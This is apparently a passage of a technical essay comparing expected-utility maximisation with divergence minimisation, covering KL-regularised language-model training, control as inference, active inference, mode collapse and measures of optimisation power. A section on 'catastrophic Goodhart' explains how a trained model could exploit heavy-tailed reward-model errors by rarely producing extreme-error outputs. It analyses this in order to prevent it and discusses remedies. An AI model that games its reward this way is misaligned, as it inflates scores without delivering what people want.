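
In the running example, we compare A for certain with an even chance of A or C. The first has zero entropy, so we pair it with a fair coin. The second already has entropy 0.693, so we pair it with a coin that always lands heads. The target assigns equal probability to heads and tails.

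| Option | Coin | Combined entropy (nats) | Cross-entropy to enlarged target | Divergence before adding the coin | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | Fair | 0.693 | 1.101 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Even chance of A or C | Always heads | 0.693 | 2.101 | 0.714 | 1.408 |

The gap between the divergences grows from 0.307 to exactly 1, which equals the gap in expected utility. The two joint distributions are the same as those in the swap example, with the coin replacing the surroundings. The formal route gives the agent an imaginary environment that absorbs any entropy its choice removes.

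The target has to give heads and tails equal probability. If it gave heads a probability of 0.9, tails would have a code length of 2.303 nats and heads 0.105. The option with the fair coin would then have a cross-entropy of 1.612, against 1.513 for the option whose coin always lands heads, and the agent would give up a guaranteed A to avoid tails.

### How closely the options resemble the enlarged target

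The enlarged target in this example has an entropy of 0.832 + 0.693 = 1.526 nats (summed before rounding), while each option has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Identical distributions have the same entropy, so neither option can match the target. Their divergences, 0.408 and 1.408, are their cross-entropies to the original target.

To extend the options to lotteries over all three outcomes, we can set h = ln 3 and use a three-sided die that the target treats as fair. The total divergence is then the divergence over A, B and C plus an extra term from the die, equal to the amount by which its entropy falls short of ln 3.

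| Option | Entropy of die (nats) | Divergence over A, B and C | Divergence due to the die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1.099 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Lottery equal to the target | 0.266 | 0 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| B for certain | 1.099 | 1.408 | 0 | 1.408 |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.405 | 0.714 | 0.693 | 1.408 |
| Equal chances of A, B and C | 0 | 0.309 | 1.099 | 1.408 |

The lottery that copies the original target still matches it perfectly over A, B and C. It loses to the lottery that gives A with certainty because its die is far from fair, which is purely a result of the construction. The penalty in the fourth column is the entropy of the original lottery, the same H(p) that separates cross-entropy from divergence. Adding the die moves this term inside the divergence, where it looks like a mismatch with the target.

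If the agent has an option with less entropy than the original target, no choice of extra variable can give its options as much entropy as the enlarged target. If the extra variable has k values, the enlarged target has entropy H(q) + ln k. An option with H(p) below H(q) can have at most H(p) + ln k, which is less. The construction gives every option the same entropy, so every option has less entropy than the enlarged target. An agent that can make any outcome certain has an option with zero entropy, which is always below H(q) because a target built from a finite utility function on two or more outcomes has positive entropy.

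Wentworth's phrase is therefore right as a comparison between options. An expected utility maximiser picks the available option with the smallest divergence from the enlarged target. But that divergence may still be large, and the chosen option may resemble the target less than a rejected option does over the outcomes the agent cares about.

The literal reading holds under the stricter assumption that the entropy of the original outcomes is fixed. This can happen when the randomness comes from outside the agent. Suppose an agent must assign two different prizes to the sides of a fair coin. Each of its three options has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the options rank the same way on both measures without any extra variables.

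| Prizes | Expected utility | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.214 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.714 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 1.214 |

This agent picks the closest option but can't match the target. An agent that could choose any distribution over A, B and C with an entropy of 0.693 could get a higher expected utility, 1.696, with probabilities of about 0.748, 0.199 and 0.053. That distribution is exactly the target for α ≈ 1.33. Because this target has the required entropy, the agent can copy it and reduce the divergence to zero. With entropy fixed, the distribution with the smallest divergence also has the highest expected utility. The agent's preferences don't determine α, but here the entropy constraint fixes its value. The same distribution is also the closest one available to the target at α = 1, with a divergence of 0.019.

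## Building an agent that does match its target

An expected utility maximiser matches its target distribution only when its circumstances hold its entropy at the right value. Another way to get a match is to change what the agent maximises. This is useful for language models, which define a probability distribution over texts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if training only maximises a reward, the best model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Such a model would always write the same thing, which is undesirable even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

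### Charging for departures from a default

The usual remedy starts from a default distribution p₀, which describes what happens if the agent makes no effort to change it. In language-model training, p₀ is the model as it was before the rewards arrived. The agent maximises

E_p[u] − λKL(p‖p₀),

where λ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the default. Both terms are averages under p, so we can combine them:

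−λ Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / (p₀(x) exp(u(x)/λ)) ).

Dividing the denominator by its sum turns it into a probability distribution,

q*(x) = p₀(x) exp(u(x)/λ)/Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(u(x)/λ),

and the objective becomes λ ln Z − λKL(p‖q*). Since λ and Z are the same for every p, the agent minimises its divergence from q*. If it can produce any distribution, it produces q* exactly.

This q* is the target distribution with inverse temperature α = 1/λ and reference measure p₀. It also has the form of a Bayesian update, with p₀ as the prior and exp(u/λ) in place of the likelihood. If the default p₀ is uniform, q* reduces to the divergence minimiser.

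Suppose the default gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, and their utilities are 2, 1 and 0 as before.

| λ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected utility | Divergence from default (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without limit (default) | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.110 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.201 | 0.739 | 0.322 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 0.832 | 0.917 |
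| 0.2 | 0.939 | 0.057 | 0.004 | 1.935 | 4.219 |

Here α changes what the agent does. Doubling all the utilities has the same effect as halving λ, so the unit of utility now matters. As λ goes to zero, the agent approaches expected utility maximisation and makes A certain in the limit, as Millidge and colleagues describe for sharply peaked targets. At every λ above zero, the agent still violates the independence axiom, as other divergence minimisers do.

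Because the default supplies weights for the outcomes, splitting C into variants no longer changes its total probability. However, someone has to choose p₀, and an outcome with a default probability of zero also has zero probability in the target, no matter how high its utility.

Economists and cognitive scientists also use this formula. In information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory developed by Ortega, Braun and others, p₀ is the agent's behaviour before it thinks and p is its behaviour afterwards. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, describes the divergence between them as a limit on deliberation, measured in nats. To see why a logarithm might measure effort, suppose an agent looks for an outcome A, which has probability 1/100 under p₀, by drawing outcomes from p₀ until A turns up. It needs 100 draws on average, and the divergence from p₀ of a distribution that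 makes A certain is the logarithm of that number, ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats.

On this reading, λ is the utility an agent gives up for each nat of thought. If λ is 0.5, the agent stops deliberating at 0.917 nats, because further thought would raise expected utility by less than 0.5 per nat. If λ is zero, the agent continues until it reaches A.

### Conditioning on success

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take, arrived at a similar target by treating planning as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of the agent's model of the world. "Yes" means that the step was optimal and has probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it took. Positive rewards would give probabilities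 above 1, but subtracting a constant from all rewards or using exp(r) as an unnormalised weight avoids this without changing the result of the inference.

If actions have certain results, the highest-reward course of action is the most probable one. With chance involved, something goes wrong. Let the agent choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, with both choices equally likely beforehand. Each choice gets a weight equal to its average of exp(u):

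B for certain: exp(1) ≈ 2.72

Even chance of A or C: ½ exp(2) + ½ exp(0) ≈ 4.19.

Both options have an expected utility of 1, but after conditioning on success the agent picks the gamble with probability 0.61. With equal reference weights, the average of exp(u) is Z times the average target probability, so conditioning on success repeats the error of using target probabilities as utilities.

Bad outcomes barely lower a gamble's weight. If C had a utility of −1000, the gamble's expected utility would be −499, but its weight would fall only to 3.69, which is still higher than B's.

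Levine attributes the fault to how the inference changes the dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to results. Someone who learns that a gamble succeeded should conclude that the coin probably landed in their favour, and here the chance of A rises from 0.5 to 0.88. An agent that plans with the revised probability acts as if it had some control over the coin.

The standard remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the probabilities of actions vary. We can write this in terms of a default over pairs of actions and outcomes, where the agent picks action a with default probability π₀(a) and the world then produces x with probability p(x|a). The unrestricted target over pairs changes the probabilities of both actions and outcomes, which is how the false control over the coin gets in. If p(x|a) has to stay as it is, it cancels inside the divergence, and the agent maximises

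E[u] − λKL(π‖π₀).

The best solution chooses each action with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp( E[u|a]/λ ). This takes the exponential of the average utility instead of averaging the exponentials. In the original example, B and the gamble now get equal probability, and the agent almost never gambles when C has a utility of −1000. In a multi-step problem, the same correction changes the value of an action from r + ln E[exp(V)] to r + E[V], where V is the value of the next state.

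Levine points out that lowering the temperature, which is equivalent to λ, brings back standard reward maximisation. This holds when actions have deterministic results or the dynamics are held fixed. Otherwise, a lower temperature makes the agent more reckless. At λ = 0.1, it would prefer a 1 in 20,000 chance of A, with C otherwise, to a guaranteed B.

An agent with fixed dynamics doesn't match a target over outcomes the way an unrestricted divergence minimiser does. It gets a bonus only for unpredictability in its own actions, so it has no reason to prefer an even chance of A or C to getting B for certain.

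### Paying for information

In active inference, an agent often can't see the state of the world directly and has to infer it from observations. It plans by minimising its expected free energy, which with exact inference is

G = −(expected information gain) − E_p[ln q(o)].

Here o is an observation, p(o) is the probability the agent predicts for it under a given action, and q(o) is its preference distribution. The information gain is the KL divergence from the agent's beliefs about the hidden state before the observation to its beliefs afterwards. The remaining term, −E_p[ln q(o)], is the cross-entropy H(p,q). If q is the target distribution for a utility function over observations, then

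G = ln Z − αE_p[u] − (expected information gain),

so the agent maximises expected utility plus 1/α units for every nat it expects to learn.

The divergence objective of Millidge and colleagues, KL(p‖q), rewards the whole entropy of the observations. They show that part of this entropy is information gain. The rest is noise, the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state:

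H(p) = (expected information gain) + (expected noise).

This gives three objectives that differ only in what they subtract from cross-entropy. To compare them, let the observations be A, B and C, with α = 1, and consider two versions of the even chance of A or C. In the first, a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down determines the result, so the result reveals the switch's position. In the second, a coin toss unrelated to any hidden state determines the result.

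| Option | Information gain (nats) | Noise (nats) | Cross-entropy | Expected free energy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 0 | 0 | 1.408 | 1.408 | 1.408 |
| A or C, hidden switch | 0.693 | 0 | 1.408 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| A or C, unrelated coin | 0 | 0.693 | 1.408 | 1.408 | 0.714 |

The expected utility maximiser is indifferent among all three options. The active inference agent prefers to learn the position of the switch, and the divergence minimiser values both gambles equally. Whether something counts as information or noise depends on the agent's model. If the model treated the coin as a hidden state, the last two rows would be identical.

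An agent that maximises Millidge and colleagues' evidence objective, the average of ln q, places neither positive nor negative value on information for its own sake, as the tie in the cross-entropy column shows. They also claim that maximising this objective effectively requires an agent to minimise information gain, which they derive by writing the objective as a divergence plus an entropy penalty. But the divergence already contains an entropy bonus of the same size, which cancels the penalty.

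An expected utility maximiser values information it can use. Kuhn makes this point with a T-shaped maze, a standard test in the active inference literature. One arm holds a reward of 1 and the other a punishment of −1, the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered, and a cue elsewhere shows where the reward is. With two moves available, picking an arm blindly has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, while checking the cue and then collecting the reward has an expected utility of 1, so an expected utility maximiser that plans both moves checks the cue. Kuhn was replying to proponents of active inference who had written that an expected utility agent would be indifferent to the cue.

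Kuhn was testing a claim that active inference contains expected utility theory as a special case. To compare the two, Kuhn adds the limit on deliberation to expected utility and uses the solution of the limited problem as a preference distribution. If the agent can observe the state completely, there is no noise and the result is the same as active inference, because both agents minimise KL(p‖q). If the state is hidden, the bounded agent minimises expected free energy minus the expected noise, so unlike an active inference agent, it favours unpredictable observations for their own sake.

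The equivalence assumes, as Kuhn briefly states, that the preference distribution doesn't depend on the action. In Kuhn's starting formula, the default does depend on the action, because it is the probability of each state given that action. If the agent could move away from those probabilities by accepting a penalty, the best value it could get from an action would be λ ln E[exp(u/λ)], which gives the reckless ranking from control as inference. A fixed default avoids this and gives the divergence minimiser.

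Kuhn's other example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One offers a 60 per cent chance of a flight from 1 kilometre, the other a 40 per cent chance of a flight from 1.5 kilometres, and failure on either means ending up in a chasm at height 0. Both options have the same average height, 0.6 kilometres, and the same entropy, 0.673 nats, so an active inference agent whose target is built from the heights is indifferent. An economist would give a cautious paraglider a utility function that rises more slowly than height, such as its square root, and this paraglider would choose the safer mountain. An active inference agent whose target is built from the square root would choose it too. As Kuhn recognises, the dispute is over whether agents in active inference can each have their own utility function.

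### Language models that settle on one answer

Developers train language models with the regularised objective partly to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a perfectly trained model would look like. Its distribution is q*, and dividing the formula for one text x by the formula for another text y removes Z:

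ln( q*(x)/q*(y) ) = ln( p₀(x)/p₀(y) ) + ( u(x) − u(y) )/λ.

Two texts therefore keep their default odds, adjusted by the difference in reward divided by λ.

With weak regularisation, small differences in reward can outweigh large differences in how likely texts are by default. GX-Chen and colleagues describe λ = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two texts are equally likely by default and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward is exp(100) times as likely under the target, a factor of more than 10^43. The target then has almost all its probability on the texts with the highest reward.

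*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse", because every action with a positive default probability keeps a positive probability. The theorem is correct, but a positive probability can be as small as 10^(−43), and no one would ever see a text that unlikely in a sample.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. A program that checks mathematics answers might give 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every wrong one. The reward term cancels when we compare two correct solutions, so they keep their default odds at every λ. If the original model wrote one of them 15 times as often as the other, the ideal trained model does too, even though an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between them.

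When two texts differ in both reward and default probability, λ determines which is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a distribution over 100 tokens, the units from which language models build text, with two regions of high reward. One region had a reward of 0.75 and a log default probability of about −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log default probability of about −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at λ = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. In the simulation, the more likely region did switch between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

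They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of λ values and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary regularisation ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model favoured.

This collapse goes further than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original odds of 1 against 2, so a model that reached it would still produce some 2s unless the original almost never did. A run that settled on 2 can't have reached a target that favours 1. Training must therefore explain part of the loss of variety. The abstract of the ICLR version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective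 "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". That explanation fits the cases with unequal rewards and weak regularisation better than it fits this experiment.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation for such a gap. A neural network may be unable to produce the target exactly, so it ends up with the closest distribution it can produce. Suppose the original model gives each of 50 correct answers a probability of 1 per cent and gives the remaining 50 per cent to wrong answers. The target at λ = 0.001 is an even spread over the correct answers. Suppose also that the network can't produce this spread without making some mistakes.

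| Distribution | Expected reward | Divergence from default (nats) | Objective at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over correct answers (out of reach) | 1 | 0.693 | 0.9993 |
| Same spread, with 1% wrong answers | 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.9894 |
| One correct answer every time | 1 | 4.605 | 0.9954 |

The network scores better by repeating one answer than by giving varied answers and making a mistake one time in a hundred. Above λ ≈ 0.0025, the varied distribution would score better. The paper presents the general mechanism as a qualitative prediction. Hafner and colleagues make the related observation that the choice of divergence affects the solution when the target cannot be reached.

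GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to choose the target first and work out the rewards from it. Any distribution q becomes the target if the utility is λ ln( q(x)/p₀(x) ), as long as p₀ is positive wherever q is. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), applies this idea to answers above a quality threshold. It takes the good answer z with the highest default probability and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

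u(z) + λ ln( p₀(z)/p₀(y) ).

An answer that is 15 times less likely than z by default gets an extra reward of λ ln 15, which is only 0.0027 at λ = 0.001. With these additions, all good answers are equally likely in the target. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the right format.

The results were less clear on open-ended chat questions. The team trained the model Qwen3-1.7B against one automatic scorer and tested it with another. In the table, GRPO and RLOO are standard training algorithms, and "distinct answers" is the average number of substantively different responses to a question.

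| Training | Training scorer | Separate scorer | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA with KL(p‖p₀) | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA with KL(p₀‖p) | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed divergence clearly produced more distinct answers than RLOO. Neither version improved semantic diversity. In tests on models that design drug molecules, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules on average in all four comparisons, for example 6,834 against 6,569. But in that comparison, its molecules fell into fewer structurally different groups, 59 against 67.

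### Utilities with heavy tails

All these results assume that q* exists. Even with a default distribution as the reference measure, Z can be infinite if utility has no upper limit and very high values are not rare enough under the default. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what KL regularisation does in that case.

They use the standard definition of a heavy tail. Utility is heavy-tailed under p₀ if, for every positive t, the product

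exp(tx) × (chance of a utility above x)

grows without limit as x increases. The average of exp(tu) under p₀ is at least as large as this product for every x, so it is infinite. Setting t = 1/λ shows that Z is infinite at every λ, and no target distribution exists.

The regularised agent then has no best option, because it can raise expected utility without limit for almost no penalty. Suppose the probability of a utility above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. The agent picks a high threshold T and raises the probability of exceeding it to 10/T, keeping the relative probabilities of outcomes on each side of T the same.

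| Threshold T | Default chance of exceeding T | New chance | New mean utility | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^(−9) | 10^(−2) | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10^5 |
| 10^6 | 10^(−18) | 10^(−5) | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10^8 |
| 10^9 | 10^(−27) | 10^(−8) | 16.5 | 0.0000004 | 10^11 |

The mean stays at eleven times its default value while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Replacing the 10 with a million would raise the mean to about 1.5 million, and the divergence would still be close to zero for a large enough threshold. The penalty can't prevent such increases in the mean, however high λ is.

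Kwa and colleagues consider the case where the reward is a flawed measure of what people want. They write the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a model can get an enormous average reward by very rarely producing responses with extreme errors and otherwise behaving like the original model, so the average true value is no better than before. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value achieved grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

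Existing reward models seem safe in this respect. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores from two reward models looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random strings. They also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but its log-probability under the original model was about −1,340. A model that produced this string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original and would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

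This evidence is limited because the reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The reassuring theorem also assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. However, they think the catastrophic policies are only one of many families of high-reward policies, and they expect actual training to produce the others more often.

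Other divergences can close the loophole. The chi-squared divergence, the average under p₀ of (p/p₀ − 1)², rises with the threshold in the table instead of vanishing. If utility has finite variance under the default, mean utility can't increase by more than the square root of the product of that variance and this divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies the related Rényi divergences, which at order 2 equal ln(1 + chi-squared). Common open-source reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so its experiments use rewards with artificially heavy tails. They test the remedy but don't show that the problem has occurred in practice.

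Capping the reward, which Kwa and colleagues also suggest, restores the target distribution but not the variety of outcomes in it. If we cap utility at 1,000 in the example, the outcomes at the cap have a default probability of only one in a billion, but they get almost all of the target's probability at λ = 1. Their share doesn't fall below half until λ reaches about 48.

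## Measuring optimisation in bits

The conversion turns every gain in expected utility into a shorter average code, so it seems to provide a unit for how much a system has been optimised. Wentworth makes this claim in the comments on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, arguing that a change in utility is large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function, whereas compression gives changes a meaningful size.

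His own definition doesn't support this. In the running example, moving from C to A shortens the code by 2α nats, which is 2.9 bits at α = 1 and 14.4 bits at α = 5. The agent's preferences don't determine α, so they don't determine the number of bits either.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

An older measure has no α in it. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an optimiser's ranking of the outcomes and a baseline b, which gives each outcome a weight for how likely it would be without any optimisation. The optimisation needed to reach outcome x is then

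−log₂ b(outcomes at least as good as x).

If only one outcome in a thousand is as good as the one that occurred, the score is about 10 bits. With equal weights on A, B and C, outcome A scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at every α. The last column of the table uses the default distribution from the language-model example, which assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 to A, B and C.

| Outcome | Code length saved relative to C, α = 1 (bits) | Same, α = 5 | Outcome count, equal weights (bits) | Outcome count, default weights |
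|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.89 | 14.43 | 1.58 | 6.64 |
| B | 1.44 | 7.21 | 0.58 | 3.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bit count depends on the baseline as heavily as code length depends on α. Splitting C into 100 variants and weighting all 102 outcomes equally would raise A's score from 1.58 to 6.67 bits.

The score also depends only on the order of the outcomes. If B's utility rose from 1 to 1.99, B would still score 0.58 bits. Averaging the scores can therefore misrank lotteries. A 40 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, scores 0.63 bits on average, more than B, although its expected utility is only 0.8, compared with 1 for B. For uncertain consequences, Yudkowsky suggests scoring a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. This ranks the lotteries correctly but requires a baseline over plans.

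He interprets the score as a measure of how surprising a result this good would be if there were no optimiser. A commenter objected that this resembles a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Judging the strength of the evidence also requires an estimate of what an optimiser would have achieved.

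An observer who invents the preference after seeing the result can make the score as high as the baseline allows. Any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if the observer supposes a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky guards against this by also counting the bits needed to describe what the mind wants and how powerful it is. That description has to shorten the description of later events by more than its own length. Specifying an arbitrary string of 30 flips takes 30 bits, so supposing a mind that wanted it saves no bits overall.

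### Convergence despite disturbances

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still converges to the same answer. A satellite in orbit doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after being knocked slightly off course.

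Flint grades such systems by their robustness, by how cleanly they divide into an optimiser and a thing optimised, and by how small a change would redirect them to another target. Another natural score would be the logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target's, but it would not distinguish the two cases in his example of a ball in a valley. A ball rolling by itself and a ball helped by a robot have the same starting positions and the same target at the bottom, so their scores over the ball's positions are equal, even though only the robot can get the ball past a barrier.

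The ratio can also be high where few people would see any optimisation. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, gives the example of a cap that keeps water in a bottle. If the water would otherwise evaporate into a room with 100,000 times the bottle's volume, the cap saves almost 17 bits for the position of each water molecule. The page notes that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

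Flint treats the optimiser and the thing optimised as one physically closed system. The volume of microstates in a closed system can't shrink, so the basin and the target have to be sets of visible configurations. Someone has to decide what to count when measuring these sets, just as when counting outcomes.

### A preference that most states satisfy

A reader posting as localdeity tested Wentworth's claim with a hypothetical world of 2^100 possible states, where the reader hates 2^98 states picked at random and likes the rest. Specifying a liked state takes log₂(3 × 2^98) ≈ 99.58 bits, compared with 100 bits for an arbitrary state. Satisfying the preference therefore shrinks the space by only 0.42 bits, however strong the preference is.

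Wentworth called this "a feature, not a bug". Someone who likes three quarters of all states has a very large target to hit. Satisfying that preference also probably requires little sacrifice from other agents, which matters if the agents are negotiating.

If the states are about equally likely to begin with, this is a reasonable defence of the outcome count, which gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits here, but not of description length as he defines it. The 0.42 bits is the difference in length between a code for all states and a code for liked states only, while his definition keeps a single code and changes the state. With utilities of 1 and 0, moving from a random state to a liked one shortens the description by α/4 nats on average, or 0.36 bits at α = 1 and 1.80 bits at α = 5.

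localdeity then divided the liked states into halves worth 1 and 2, and considered giving the hated states a utility of 0, −100 or −10^100. These utility functions represent different preferences, because an agent with the last one would accept only a minute risk of a hated state. Counting states gives 0.42 bits for avoiding the hated states in all three cases. Code length does distinguish them. When the hated states have utility −100, moving from one of them to a state worth 1 saves 101 times as many bits as moving from 1 to 2, whatever α is. Code length thus has meaningful ratios but no fixed unit, while the outcome count has a unit but no information about the size of the gaps.

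### Bits and effort

The reader's next examples show that an outcome requiring more bits of optimisation is not necessarily harder to achieve. Choosing 100 digits and typing them picks out one string from 10^100, or 332 bits. Making one's net worth exactly $10^12, when it could have been any whole number of dollars from zero up to that amount, takes only about 40 bits but is far harder.

Treating every level of wealth as equally likely is unrealistic, but a better baseline wouldn't reverse the comparison, because the default chance of such a fortune would have to be below 1 in 10^100. The example is a valid objection to using bits as a measure of effort, but Yudkowsky had already rejected that interpretation in 2008. A reader had suggested that climbing a single hill takes less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied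 that effort depends on how a particular mind searches, and that chess might be trivial for a mind able to write a simple chess program.

In a third example, three outcomes require the same number of bits but different amounts of energy. A wall has 10 rows of 10 cubby-holes, and there are 10 heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column and a third in the top row. If the rocks are identical and each hole takes one, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 arrangements, so each person wants a 44-bit result. If each rock weighs 10 kilograms and the rows are 30 centimetres apart, filling the top row takes about 2,650 joules more than filling the bottom row, and filling the left column takes half that much extra.

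Wentworth answered that the example leaves out most of the world, and that energy matters because it is limited and has many other uses. The energy spent lifting rocks could have shortened the description of something else, so a complete calculation would count that lost opportunity against the person who wants the top row. He added that standard arguments that rational agents maximise expected utility also assume such a shared resource and use it as a measuring stick.

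The reply works for a single agent whose utility function covers both rocks and energy, but the penalty then comes from the utility of the energy. Suppose each 1,000 joules left over adds half a unit of utility. The extra lifting then lowers utility by 1.3 units, which is 1.9 bits at α = 1 and 9.5 bits at α = 5. These bits are expected utility in another unit, and how many there are again depends on α.

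In the essay, Wentworth suggests that negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, could serve as a universal resource. localdeity objects that a charged battery has few possible microstates, while the same energy released as heat has many. Someone who uses the battery to power a robot that turns a huge stone die to a chosen face therefore leaves the world with more possible states than someone who wants the battery left alone. One joule of heat at room temperature adds about 3.5 × 10^20 bits of entropy, while fixing the face of a die removes at most 2.6 bits.

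This rules out a count of all microstates, but not a count relative to a preference ordering. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the right position means releasing one bit of entropy somewhere, perhaps in a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Similarly, if the person turning the die is indifferent to the heat, the heat doesn't affect the count, and getting the chosen face counts as 2.6 bits of optimisation.

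localdeity's last example is harder to answer. A third person spends the same energy arranging 1,000 small dice. That result scores about 2,585 bits, a thousand times as many as the single large die for the same energy. localdeity concluded that shrinking the state space need not go with either expected utility or cost, and thought it would be most useful as a first way of classifying a completely alien utility function.

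### Choosing a unit or giving up averages

Averaging a score over outcomes cannot produce a measure with the advantages of both code length and the outcome count. If the average ranks lotteries as expected utility does, the score must be a positive affine transformation of the utility function. Giving the baseline a score of zero fixes the additive constant but not the multiplier. Dividing by the utility gap between two chosen outcomes, such as A and C, would fix the multiplier, but the result is only expected utility on a chosen scale.

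*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent with slightly wrong values becomes more powerful, and describes the agent's power by a number k. At k = 0 the world follows a default distribution. As k rises, the expected value by the agent's own standards never falls, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. The paper's main example is a target distribution with the default as its reference measure and k in place of α. In its model of a finite world, values range from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best.

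On that scale A, B and C could have values 1, ½ and 0. With the default used above, k = 10 gives A a probability of 0.94. If someone imagines an outcome as far below C as C is below A, rescaling to include it halves the gaps between A, B and C. A's probability at k = 10 then falls to 0.43, even if the imagined outcome is impossible. Values of k also aren't comparable between kinds of optimiser, because Cross and colleagues also allow one that jumps straight to the best state at any k above zero.

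*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly treats a parameter as "optimization pressure". Its baseline is an even mixture of the best policies open to an agent that knows nothing about the reward.

Another solution is to fit the scale to the system's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a utility function predicts what a system does. They consider the most random policy at each attainable level of expected utility. For a single decision, these policies choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β plays the role of α. They select the β that best predicts the observed behaviour. Their measure is the predictive accuracy at that β minus the accuracy of guessing all actions with equal probability.

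In one example, a mouse can move towards cheese or away from it, with utility 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2 and the score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2 nats, or exactly 1 bit. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β and leaves both scores unchanged.

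For a single decision, this score equals the smallest KL divergence from random choice that any policy with the same expected utility can have. It therefore reflects the gaps between utilities but doesn't depend on their unit. The table compares it with the outcome count for an agent that can pick A, B or C with certainty.

| Agent always picks | Outcome count, equal weights (bits) | Goal-directedness (bits) |
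|---|---|---|
| A | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| B, with utility 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| B, with utility 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 1.58 |

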